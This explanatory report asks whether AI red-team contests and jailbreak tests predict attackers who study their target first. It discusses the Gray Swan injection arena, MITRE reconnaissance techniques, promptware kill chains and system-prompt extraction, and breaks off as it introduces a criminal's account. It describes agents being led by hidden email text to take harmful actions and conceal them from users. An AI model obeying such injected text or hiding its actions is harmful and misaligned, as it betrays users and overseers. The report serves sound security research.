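# Whether AI red-team and jailbreak tests predict attackers who study their target first

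## What is being predicted when a red-team result is used to judge risk?

A red-team test of an AI system is an authorised attempt to make it fail. Company staff, hired experts, contest entrants or automated software try to get a model to write something its developer forbids, give away private data or take an action that nobody asked for, and they record what worked and how often. Developers publish the results when they release a model, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) observes that regulators have begun to treat such results as their main evidence. Anyone who uses the results to judge risk is inferring how the system will fare outside the test, where attackers act without permission and may spend weeks studying a target before attacking it.

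The term "red team" comes from war games. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces its formal use to the US military of the 1960s, when a red team stood in for the Soviet Union and a blue team for the United States. Computer security adopted the term for more hands-on work. In that older and broader sense, which *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) still uses, a red team plans and carries out attacks on an organisation's systems and practices without causing lasting damage.

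### Attacks, safeguards and tests

A large language model has no fully separate channel for instructions. The developer's rules, the user's request and the document the user wants summarised all reach it as text. Developers therefore add safeguards at several points. They train the model to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (programs that screen inputs and outputs), and monitor use so that they can close the accounts of people who keep probing. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is a single method that unblocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour.

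In prompt injection, the attacker's words replace the instructions the system should follow. In direct injection the user types those words in, and in indirect injection the attacker hides them in material the system reads while working for someone else. The boundaries are disputed. The US standards agency NIST classified jailbreaks as direct prompt injection, but the software developer Simon Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called that a misclassification.

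In a hypothetical case, a company gives its staff an email agent, a language model that reads incoming mail, searches the company's files and can send replies. An employee who gets the agent to write something forbidden has jailbroken it. An outsider cannot use the agent directly but can send it mail. If the outsider sends an invoice with a hidden instruction to forward the latest contract to an unfamiliar address, and the agent follows it, that is an indirect prompt injection.

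The company could look for such failures using in-house teams, outside specialists, community events or automated methods (*Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, 2026). A contest is a test open to many entrants under common rules, usually with prizes. Testers' skill varies a good deal among these approaches. *Reality Check* (2025) points out that members of the public who join a red-team event need no expertise in adversarial testing. The approaches also differ in whether attacks are static or adaptive. A static attack is written beforehand and stays the same for every target. An adaptive attack is one the attacker revises in light of the defence or the target's responses.

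### Reconnaissance and predictive validity

Reconnaissance means learning about a particular target in order to attack it better, and an attacker who has done this is a prepared attacker. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry *Reconnaissance* includes both active and passive information gathering. Another entry, *AI Attack Staging*, covers using that knowledge to tailor the attack, for instance by training a stand-in model to practise on, and notes that some of this work happens offline, where defenders can do little about it. For the email agent, useful knowledge might be which model it runs on, which files it can reach and what an ordinary invoice looks like.

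Predictive validity is how well a test result forecasts what happens outside the test. An entrance exam has it if students with high marks tend to do well on the course later. It is easy to confuse with attack transfer, which means that an attack found on one model also works on another. If the invoice trick works on both the company's agent and a rival product, the attack has transferred, but the company still does not know how many such emails will succeed next year. A test might also forecast next year's losses fairly well even if none of its attacks works on any other model.

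A direct check of predictive validity needs a forecast made before the event and a count afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison at OpenAI, partly in retrospect, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had the candidate model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, counted the misbehaviour and compared the count with live traffic after release. For kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's evaluation built from prompts on which earlier models had failed was right 54% of the time, close to chance.

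That result is poor for deliberately difficult prompts, but it concerns ordinary users. Such prompts may resemble an attacker's far more closely than a typical customer's. Checking this would require a large body of real attack traffic for comparison, and Kaur knows of none that is public.

### Four different forecasts

Suppose the company is choosing between two email agents, A and B, and hires a team to attack each one 200 times. Ten attacks succeed against A and 40 against B. All 50 successful attacks use text hidden in the body of a message, and none reaches the payroll files. Over the next year, outsiders send 100,000 hostile emails to users of each product. Most are crude, so only 50 succeed against A and 200 against B. Half of these successes come through calendar invitations, which the testers never tried, and one of the 50 successes against A exposes the whole payroll.

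The test *ranked* the two systems correctly, but its estimate of the *absolute success rate* was off by a factor of a hundred (5% against 0.05% for A). It found one of the two *kinds of weakness* that attackers later used. A manager who took the untouched payroll files as evidence for the *absence of a serious break* made an expensive mistake, even though buying A was still the better choice. The ranking can also turn out wrong. If A sells better than B, a competent group may spend a month studying A alone, and A may then do worse than B despite looking safer in the test.

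Absolute rates are difficult to carry over because they depend on who attacks and how hard they try. Even when based on ordinary traffic, Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for one model was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations against an observed 35.2. With attackers, it is also difficult to decide what to count. Red-team exercises usually end once harmful content appears, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* notes, but a criminal still has to use that content.

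Ranking two systems requires less accurate measurement, because errors cancel out if they affect both systems equally. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which unequal errors distort the ranking. Two systems each give way to exactly half of all attacks, and an automated judge scores the outcomes with 80% accuracy on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge counts more failed attacks as successes on one system and misses more successes on the other. A buyer comparing these rates would wrongly conclude that the second system is safer.

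A red-team test can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none, according to *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Nor does finding a weakness show whether attackers will use it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) says that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. A test may therefore find an ingenious method that real attackers never need.

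A red-team test that finds no serious break may have missed a rare one. Kaur calculates that if 520 independent test prompts produce no harmful output, the true rate could still be as high as 0.57% at the usual 95% confidence level. A model that fails on one in a thousand prompts would pass such a test without a single failure 59% of the time. These figures hold only for the kind of prompts the testers drew. If attackers write a different kind, a clean result sets no upper limit on their success rate without a further assumption connecting the two kinds of prompts.

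Whether a leading model will break at all under heavy attack may be the wrong thing to forecast. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that more than 400 entrants in an indirect prompt injection contest made over 250,000 attempts and broke all 13 models. But they found far more successful attacks against some models than others. A buyer comparing the models could learn from that difference but not from a yes-or-no verdict, which was the same for all of them.

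### Success as a probability

A little notation makes it easier to see what a test leaves open. Write

P(S, a, k, t, n)

for the probability that an attack campaign causes a defined failure in system S, when the attacker has skill a, knowledge k of the target, tools t and n attempts. The failure needs a definition because a stricter or laxer scoring rule changes the number while the system stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the familiar attack success rate as an estimate of a probability of this sort, under a threat model that states what counts as success, which goals the attacker has, and the constraints, resources and information that govern the attack. The letters a, k, t and n simply split that last item into parts that can vary separately.

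Attack success rate is successful attacks divided by attempts, but studies differ on what an attempt is, and the difference can swamp everything else. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and its rival 31% on the same model. For the first, the experimenters had sampled 392 responses to each harmful request and judged the most promising. For the second, they had judged a single response. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

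P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

so a request that works once in a hundred tries succeeds at least once in 392 tries with probability 98%. The count can also run the other way. *The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that the measured rate of an unchanged attack can fall sharply when the scoring rule demands repeated success. Which figure matters depends on the attacker. Stealing one contract takes one success, while a service that sells jailbroken answers needs a method that works every day.

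A clean test can still leave a high risk of a successful attack. A run of 520 clean prompts cannot rule out a success rate of 0.57%, and by the same formula, that rate would give an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts a better than 99% chance of getting through at least once.

Independence between attempts is a strong assumption, though, and it fails when the attacker learns from them. Kaur insists that an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. Knowledge and attempts therefore can't be cleanly separated, because an attacker can use early attempts to raise k, which gives later ones a higher p. Monitoring has the opposite effect, since each strange email raises the chance that somebody blocks the sender.

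A red-team test estimates P at one setting of skill, knowledge, tools and attempts. The organisers choose that setting, knowingly or not, when they pick the team, brief it, and fix its methods and deadline. Predicting a real attack means estimating P at a different setting. There is a formula for adjusting the number of attempts, n, though it rests on a doubtful assumption. No such formula exists for attacker knowledge, k, so only experiments that vary what attackers know can show how P changes with it. The system may also change after the test. CSET calls a red-team result a snapshot because developers keep changing both the model and its guardrails.

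### Why the error can run either way

Real attackers face fewer constraints than testers but often start with less information. The organisers of a test may tell their team which model the email agent uses, what its classifier blocks and whether each attempt worked. An outsider has to discover all this, and may send an invoice without ever learning whether the agent read it. But testers have only days or weeks and a limited budget, and the rules may forbid them from attacking the surrounding software. An outsider can practise elsewhere, wait for an update and try again.

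In an invented example for the email agent, well-briefed testers succeed with 5% of their attempts and have time for 20, which gives them a 64% chance of at least one success. An outsider who knows nothing of the classifier succeeds with 0.5% of attempts. That outsider has a 22% chance of at least one success with 50 emails and over 99% with 1,000, so the testers' 64% overstates the risk in the first case and understates it in the second. The company can't tell from the 5% or the 64% which of these outsiders it will face.

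### What "red-teaming" came to mean

In computer security, a red team's job includes finding out about the target. AI testing has largely left that part out, and the term "red-teaming" has narrowed as well. After the 2024 meeting of DEF CON, a large hacker conference, CSET (2024) reported that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for adversarial testing by prompt. In the vast majority of conversations there, people assumed that the tester types prompts into a language model, and they used other terms for attacks on the model itself and on the software around it. A year earlier, CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* found that Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA described red-teaming programmes that covered both kinds of attack. The 2024 report is weak evidence about the whole field because it draws on talks and conversations at a single conference.

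Later, more systematic evidence mostly agrees. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compares 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on the older practice of red-teaming in computer security. None of the AI papers reports a stage for preparing before the engagement, scanning the target or analysing its vulnerabilities. (No security paper reports an attack on an AI component.) As recently as January 2026, Chouldechova and colleagues described prompting, by people or by other models, as the setting in which researchers most commonly report attack success rates.

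Company red teams may well do reconnaissance that they never publish, and CSET complains that outsiders can see little of private testing. The systems being tested can also do more than before. In the contest that CAISI describes, entrants attacked agents that use tools, write code and operate computers, which are much closer to the company's email agent than a chat window is. The attacks still consisted of instructions placed where a model would read them.

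## What do contests and red-team tests give attackers, and what do they withhold?

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests AI models for their developers, ran the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the contest in which CAISI saw all 13 models break. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and results. Whether the contest's success rates overstate or understate how often a prepared attacker would succeed depends on what Gray Swan showed entrants and what it withheld, and this differs in other kinds of test.

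### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan wrote 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several developers. Eighteen involve an agent that calls tools such as a mail client or an online shop, 15 involve a coding agent, and 8 involve an agent that operates a computer through screenshots. Each scenario starts partway through an ordinary conversation. In one, the user has asked for any urgent emails and the agent has opened the inbox. Part of a marketing email is blank, and the entrant fills it in. The agent then has one turn, in which it may call several tools before it answers the user.

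An attack generally succeeded only if the agent took one specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its answer. In the inbox scenario, the agent had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the answer from 0 to 10 on concealment and similar criteria. Gray Swan set the pass mark at 7 based on its experience with earlier contests.

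Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000. They made 271,588 attempts, excluding exact repeats, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. An attempt is one attack text tried on one model in one scenario. Entrants saw the agent's answer before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted 67,634 times. A working attack that its author never submitted therefore counts as a failure.

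Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of about 12,000 attempts) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of 19,600). Entrants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 37 behaviours in the main rounds (the other four belonged to a pilot) and Opus 4.5 on 13. So Opus 4.5 looks 17 times as resistant by the share of attempts that succeeded, but less than three times as resistant by the number of behaviours broken at least once. The second comparison is more relevant to an attacker who needs only one way in and has time to look for it.

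Success rates also varied by type of agent. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on tool-using agents, 3.1% on computer-use agents and 2.5% on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from real transcripts and relied more on simulation for the others. They suspect that the realistic material resembled the models' safety training data. If so, the more artificial scenarios may overstate how vulnerable agents are.

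### Results for newer models

Those models date from late 2025. Gray Swan also keeps a benchmark, a fixed collection of attacks that it can run against each new model. The version in use in July 2026 had 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results, in which an attacker had a 2.0% chance of success within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By December the range was wider. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, again within 15 attacks.

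These figures can't be compared with the Arena's 0.5% and 8.5%, which are rates per attempt by people writing new attacks as they went. A fixed collection of attacks also favours developers who have trained on similar material. Dziemian (2026) explains in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that Gray Swan gives each developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones to train defences, but withholds the rest. Some of the improvement since 2025 may apply only to the styles of attack entrants used then.

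A live successor to the Arena opened in October 2026. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios every week until 2 November. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that every model on the public platform has guardrails. For the 2025 Arena, Gray Swan had asked vendors to switch off their filters, so attackers may face different defenses even in two live rounds.

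### Other designs

Gray Swan's earlier agent contest, in March and April 2025, was much larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people on 22 models, with more than 62,000 successes. Entrants could talk to the agent over one or more turns (direct attack) or plant instructions in data it read (indirect injection). They broke every model on every target behaviour. The paper gives an overall success rate of 12.7%, although 62,000 out of 1.8 million is only 3.4%. The rates seem to differ because the paper divides by user sessions, and one session can include many attempts. Measured by session, indirect injection succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attack 5.7%.

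In a capture-the-flag event, players break into exercises prepared by the organisers and prove it by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. In *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) studied an event that two security companies, HackerOne and Hack The Box, held in September 2025. Of 504 registrants, 217 solved at least one of the 11 challenges. About 98% of these active players solved the introductory challenge, and 34% solved the last one, which took several steps. The 98% is high partly because players who solved nothing don't count as active. Among all registrants, 42% solved the introductory challenge. Still, the drop from 98% to 34% is within the same group of people, and a third of them solved everything. An average over such a mixed group reveals little about its best members, whom a prepared attacker is more likely to resemble.

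A bug bounty is a company's offer to pay outsiders for flaws they report. The technology news site VentureBeat describes one in which Anthropic had red-teamers spend a week trying to break a new Claude model live, after testing it against an attacker that adapted to the model's behavior.

Governments also test models. VentureBeat lists UK AISI among the outside testers of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3. An institute and a developer generally agree on access, briefing, tools and time, so commissioned testing has no standard conditions to compare with those of a public contest. It can give testers much more than a public contest does. In Gray Swan's private arenas for developers, for example, Kahn reports that vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models with no guardrails.

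| Condition | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | 2025 agent contest | Capture-the-flag event | Anthropic's one-week bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Web interface, vendors' filters off | Web interface, simulated tools | A separate copy of each challenge | Live model |
| Knowledge of the target | Whole prior conversation and exact target action; no model name or full tool definitions | Target behaviours and judging criteria; no model name | A described scenario for each challenge | Developer known |
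| Outside tools | General platform rule: no automated tools, scripts or bots | No automation; attacks written by hand | No rule stated in the study | Depends on the programme's terms |
| Feedback | Agent's answer at once, verdict on request | Instant verdict from AI judges, appeal to human experts | Flag obtained or not | Model's live answers |
| Time | Three weeks | 30 days | Ten days | One week |
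| Number of turns | One | Several allowed | Several needed in harder challenges | Depends on the programme's terms |
| Goal | One specified harmful action, usually concealed | As many behaviours on as many models as possible | A secret or a manipulated output | A break of the model |
| Reward | $40,000 in total | $171,800 in total | Points for each challenge | Payment for accepted findings |

### Rules on automation and AI help

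In June 2025, Gray Swan's general rules barred entrants from using automated tools, scripts or bots to generate or submit jailbreaks, and required them to write every submission by hand. The rules page for the 2025 agent contest, *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, repeats the ban. Dziemian and colleagues mention no separate rule for the Arena.

Gray Swan's rules on automation have varied from one contest to the next. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* lets entrants use AI tools to help write attacks, as long as a person sends each message. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* prohibits any automated tooling. Kahn reports that the relaunched platform requires a human to drive each AI agent. Practice may be looser than the strictest wording suggests. In an interview that Gray Swan published, an entrant says he asked Claude to write a 4,225-word prompt. Other organisers have never banned automated tools.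 Microsoft (2024) let entrants to its contest on a simulated email service use programs to submit attacks.

A prepared attacker can automate whatever they like, so a test that bans automation is too mild. A comparison published by OpenAI gives some idea of how much. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, 2026) describes a model of the same name that OpenAI trained to attack other models, using as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of that type. OpenAI then rebuilt the Arena and had both people and GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios and the people found one in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.

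The figures come from OpenAI, and The Decoder does not say how many attempts each side had. A difference in attempts could explain much of the gap. Training GPT-Red is also far beyond an ordinary criminal's means. But both sides attacked the same target in the same scenarios, so the people's 13% was far below the most an attacker could achieve under those conditions.

OpenAI has since trained its own models on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attempt against the same model succeeds 3.1% of the time, according to figures Schneier quotes. The comparison is rough because Gray Swan's attacks are indirect, but a buyer who saw only the first figure would get a much more favorable impression of the model's security.

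### Are the Arena's rates an upper bound?

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack, and say that the rates do not measure how often real attacks succeed. They argue that entrants had information an outsider would need reconnaissance to learn. Entrants read the whole conversation before writing their attacks, saw which tools the agent had already used, and knew the exact action to aim for, down to the arguments of the tool call. To repeat the inbox attack on a real company, an outsider would have to know that somebody was about to ask the agent for urgent mail, which message mattered, and how the agent marks a message as read.

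This is a good argument, within limits. The Arena's lack of filters strengthens it, because deployed products usually have some. The Space Lab reports that in a browser test of Claude Opus 5, 3.7% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, and none succeeded in 129 scenarios once Anthropic had switched on its additional safeguards. For both reasons, the Arena's results probably overstate what an outsider would achieve.

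However, entrants did not know which model they were attacking and saw only part of how its tools worked. In the 2025 agent contest, trying to identify a model could lead to disqualification, which in effect banned basic reconnaissance. Someone attacking a named product may learn which model it uses from a press release, so in this respect the contests understate a prepared attacker's success.

The larger difficulty is that an upper bound must hold for the best attack, while the Arena's rates are averages over all of them. Suppose that entrants make 1,000 attempts on a model. Of these, 990 are early drafts with a 0.1% chance of success each, and ten are polished attacks with a 50% chance. The expected success rate is

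(990 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.5) / 1,000 ≈ 0.6%

which is close to the figure for Opus 4.5. An attacker who has rehearsed throws the drafts away and sends a polished attack, with a 50% chance.

When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude or GPT model they had first broken, at least half worked again. Against Opus 4.5, 0.5% of all attempts succeeded, while attacks that had already worked once succeeded at least 50% of the time, or at least a hundred times as often. The rerun rate is too high for real use, because the reruns repeated exactly the same conversation and a live inbox changes from day to day.

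A separate Gray Swan benchmark, made up of attacks that the company classed as very strong, supports the same conclusion. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks succeeded in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100. The single-attempt rate is about nine times the Arena's 0.5%, but the comparison is rough because the scenarios differ. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time, and at least one of 100 would succeed 99% of the time. The reported figures are lower, by a wide margin at 100, which suggests that the average combines some targets that fail almost immediately with others that resist every attack in the collection.

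Beginners don't seem to explain the low average. The 50 most active entrants made about 88% of the attempts, nearly 4,800 each, and the top 50 also account for about 88% of the successes. If these are largely the same people, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else, and most of the failures are experienced entrants' drafts. Skill shows more clearly in the best finds. One person contributed all 63 versions of a single attack that, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

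The scoring rule lowers the rates further by counting an attack only if the model's answer also conceals it from the user. A thief who already has the contract may not care whether the user finds out afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its answer met the concealment conditions in only about half of those cases. Opus 4.5 met them in 24% of its cases, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its published rate.

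The Arena's success rates probably overstate how often an average attempt would work for an outsider who knows less than the entrants did and faces working filters. But they are not an upper limit for a prepared attacker who rehearses before choosing an attack, and for that attacker 0.5% is more likely too low than too high.

### Feedback, time and turns

Arena entrants saw each of the agent's answers immediately and could revise their attacks. An outsider who emails a hostile invoice and gets no reply lacks that feedback, so the Arena overstates the risk from such an attacker. But if the outsider can buy the product and send test emails to their own account, they get much the same feedback as an entrant, which removes most of the overstatement.

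A contest's deadline tends to make its results understate what attackers can do. Dziemian writes that breaks in the Arena accumulated at a roughly constant rate with no sign of a plateau. A longer contest would presumably have found more. The lack of monitoring tends to have the opposite effect, because entrants made 585 attempts each on average without anyone trying to stop them or closing their accounts. The deadline is the bigger distortion for an attacker who can practise out of sight, but the lack of monitoring may well be the bigger one for an attacker who has to practise on the live target.

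The one-turn limit matters most for jailbreaks, where the attacker can keep talking. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports a comparison of 15 models by Cisco, the network equipment company. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time in a single turn and 24.7% over a conversation. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 3.6% and 16.2%. Three Amazon models had lower rates over a conversation, including Nova Micro, which fell from 64.9% to 30.9%, so the ranking of the models also changed. Cisco used different prompts for the single-turn and multi-turn tests, which may explain some of the gap.

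A single-turn test probably understates what a patient attacker can do in a chat window. It is harder to tell whether it also understates the risk of indirect injection, because an instruction hidden in an email often has only one chance to work, but the attacker can send more emails.

### Goals and rewards

Gray Swan chose harmful actions close to what the agent was already doing, such as mishandling one email while sorting the rest. An attacker who wants an email agent to do something unrelated to its task may find this harder, and the Arena's rates would then be too high for that attacker. Dziemian and colleagues leave the effect of an action's distance from the task to later work. But entrants had to get the agent to take one exact action, so the Arena's rates are too low for a thief who would accept any file worth selling.

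Rewards decide where entrants spend their time. In the 2025 agent contest, Gray Swan put about half the prize money into leaderboards on which a second break of the same behaviour on the same model earned nothing, and ties went to the faster entrant. Another $45,000 was to be shared equally among all breaks. In the organisers' example, 3,000 breaks in the first two weeks would have earned $5 each. These prizes favoured collecting easy breaks and moving on, though there was also a $300 bonus for the first person to break every new behaviour on one model.

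The Arena also let entrants switch models. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 60% more attempts than Opus 4.5. A criminal who wants one company's files cannot switch to an easier target, and if the files are valuable enough, may spend weeks on a model that a contest entrant would leave after an evening. Contest results are therefore most likely to understate a prepared attacker's success against the most resistant models.

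The pool of entrants also changes over time. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at persuading models to break their rules. Attacking agents takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. If success rates fall from one contest to the next, a shortage of skilled entrants could be part of the reason.

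## What do real attackers learn about an AI system before they attack?

In the Arena, Gray Swan showed entrants the agent's conversation so far and told them exactly which action to aim for. A criminal has to find out this information without help. Dziemian and colleagues' upper-bound argument depends on that being hard, so it matters which facts an outsider can get.

### Six kinds of knowledge

Six kinds of knowledge would help someone attack the company's email agent.

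| Knowledge | What it means for the email agent | How an outsider could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which language model it runs on | Often public |
| Standing instructions | How it should treat mail, and what it must refuse | Public for some products; ordinary use may reveal others; a company's own additions usually need inside access |
| Tools and permissions | Whether it can send mail or open payroll files | Product documentation or ordinary use reveals the tools; the permissions one company has granted need inside access |
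| Filters | Which messages its classifier blocks | Broad categories are sometimes public; trial and error reveals more; exact settings need inside access |
| Data | Which inboxes and folders it reads | Documentation or ordinary use reveals the type of source; the contents need inside access |
| Users | Who asks it for what, and when | Names and roles are often public; habits usually need inside access |

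The model is usually the easiest part of an AI system to identify. MITRE ATLAS (July 2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes attackers searching research papers, engineering blogs and the target company's website. Once they know the model, they can look up published attacks on that kind of model or rehearse on a similar one.

The system prompt, or standing instructions, is text that a developer puts before every conversation, normally hidden from the user. An attacker may get the model to repeat it or may find it in a configuration file. In April 2026, MITRE added an entry on agent configuration files that anyone can download. These files can contain the system prompt, the list of tools and even credentials for other services. An attacker may therefore find information in a public code repository that should require inside access.

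Developers publish part of their filter design. Anthropic lists what the cybersecurity classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model should block, from writing ransomware to developing exploits. It also says it set them to block more borderline requests than on earlier models. An attacker who reads the list knows which requests to disguise, but still has to find a disguise that works by trial and error.

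Attackers have a harder time learning about a system's users. According to MITRE ATLAS, though, they can email a company's service address and look for signs in the reply that an AI agent manages the inbox. They can't learn from the reply when an employee will ask that agent for urgent mail.

### What MITRE's evidence labels show

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains that MITRE created ATLAS because traditional security models do not fully capture the ways into an AI system. The catalogue divides an attack into 16 stages, starting with reconnaissance, and lists eight reconnaissance techniques.

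MITRE labels each technique by the strength of the evidence behind it, a practice it introduced in MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). Two of the labels matter here, and insidejob, a site that republishes the catalogue, defines both. "Realized" means that someone has observed the technique in real attacks on AI systems (*Active Scanning*), and "demonstrated" means that it has worked in research or controlled environments (*Search Open Technical Databases*).

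Only two of the eight reconnaissance techniques are "Realized": active scanning (probing the target's systems directly) and gathering information about the victim's identity, such as names and email addresses. The other six are "Demonstrated", including searches for known weaknesses and for the data sources a system reads.

MITRE ATLAS lists the facts most specific to an AI agent much later, under Discovery, its tenth stage, which usually follows a break-in. These facts are the system prompt, the agent's tools, the data it can reach and the events that trigger it. ATLAS labels these entries "Demonstrated" too.

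The labels are a rough guide because they show whether anyone has seen a technique in a real attack, not how often. Active scanning also includes ordinary searches for open network ports, so its label doesn't prove that any criminal has emailed a company to find out whether an AI agent answers. But MITRE gives the "Realized" label to prompt crafting, which it defines as using knowledge of a system to write prompts that get past its defences. By that definition, some real attackers have learned enough about a target to tailor their prompts to it.

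### Studying the target, or another copy of it

MITRE's order suits a break-in at a company better than a jailbreak of a public chatbot, because anyone with an account is already talking to the target. A jailbreaker sees every answer and refusal, can ask the model about its tools and can try the same request in many forms. Facts about users hardly matter, because the attacker is the user. The main thing the attacker can't see is the monitoring, such as how many suspicious requests the developer will tolerate before closing the account.

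An outsider who plants an injection in a company's email agent can't see what the agent does with it, but may be able to practise on a copy if the company bought the agent from a software vendor. The copy will probably have the same default instructions, tools and filters. It will lack the company's files and any rules the company has added, and it won't show the attacker how the company's staff behave. If the company built the agent itself, there may be no copy to study.

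Attacks on commercial products suggest that attackers can often learn enough from a copy of the target. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) covers 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Most of the targets are named products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack AI and Google Assistant. The paper notes that in many attacks of this type, the attacker works out the later steps in advance for one application.

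In July 2025, Salesforce's Agentforce, a product for building business agents, trusted a web domain whose registration had expired. An attacker could have bought the domain for $5 and had customer records sent there. The weakness was presumably in the product rather than in one customer's setup, so an attacker could have found it before attacking, without seeing the victim's agent.

Many of the 36 cases, though, are demonstrations by security researchers. These are good evidence that studying a product can be enough to build a working attack, but much weaker evidence that criminals build attacks this way.

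### Reconnaissance after the first compromise

In a traditional kill chain, or list of the steps in an attack, the attacker studies the target before breaking in. Brodt and colleagues reverse this order for what they call promptware, meaning malicious software made of prompts. Reconnaissance begins only after the injected text has reached the model and got past its refusals. The model then follows instructions in the text to examine what is available to it, such as files, tools and places to store further instructions. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which application will read the text.

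This partly answers the argument that outsiders know too little. In the Arena's inbox attack, for example, the agent can find out which message matters and how to mark it as read, so the injected text doesn't need to include those details. The outsider also may not need to know when somebody will ask for urgent mail, if the hostile message can sit in the inbox until then.

The agent still has to obey the injected text before it can look anything up. The chance of success for one email is

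P(success) = P(agent obeys) × P(attacker reaches the goal, given that it obeys)

and reconnaissance by the injected text raises only the chance of reaching the goal once the agent obeys. Suppose, with invented figures, that the email agent obeys an uninformed outsider's text 1% of the time. If the text then has to guess which file to steal and is right 5% of the time, the attack succeeds 0.05% of the time. Having the agent search for the file might raise 5% to 40%, and overall success to 0.4%. A well-briefed tester whose text works 5% of the time, and who then gets the right file 90% of the time, succeeds at a rate of 4.5%. The tester's advantage falls from 90 times to about 11 times, which is still large.

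The search may also backfire. Each extra step gives the agent another chance to refuse and the company's monitoring another chance to notice.

There is little evidence that this kind of reconnaissance is common. Brodt and colleagues do not treat it as a necessary step, and the case they identify as the first example is a research demonstration from August 2024. Even in that demonstration, the attacker typed the prompt directly into the application instead of leaving it for someone else's agent to find.

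Attacks have also come to involve more stages. None of the three cases from 2023 went through four or more of the seven stages, but 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026 did. If attackers can plan those stages in advance by studying a product, they have less need for attack text that explores the product after it arrives.

An injection can also let the attacker keep sending instructions. Brodt and colleagues found two attacks, on ChatGPT in October 2024 and on Microsoft Copilot in January 2026, in which the injected text made the application repeatedly fetch new instructions. Both attacks could send data out. An attacker with that much control could study what the agent had found before choosing the next step, so someone who began with almost no knowledge might end up better informed than a contest entrant.

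### A criminal seller's leaked prompt

*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) gives a more direct account of a criminal's methods. Maor works for Cato Networks, which sells security products, and his account relies heavily on what the criminal posted.

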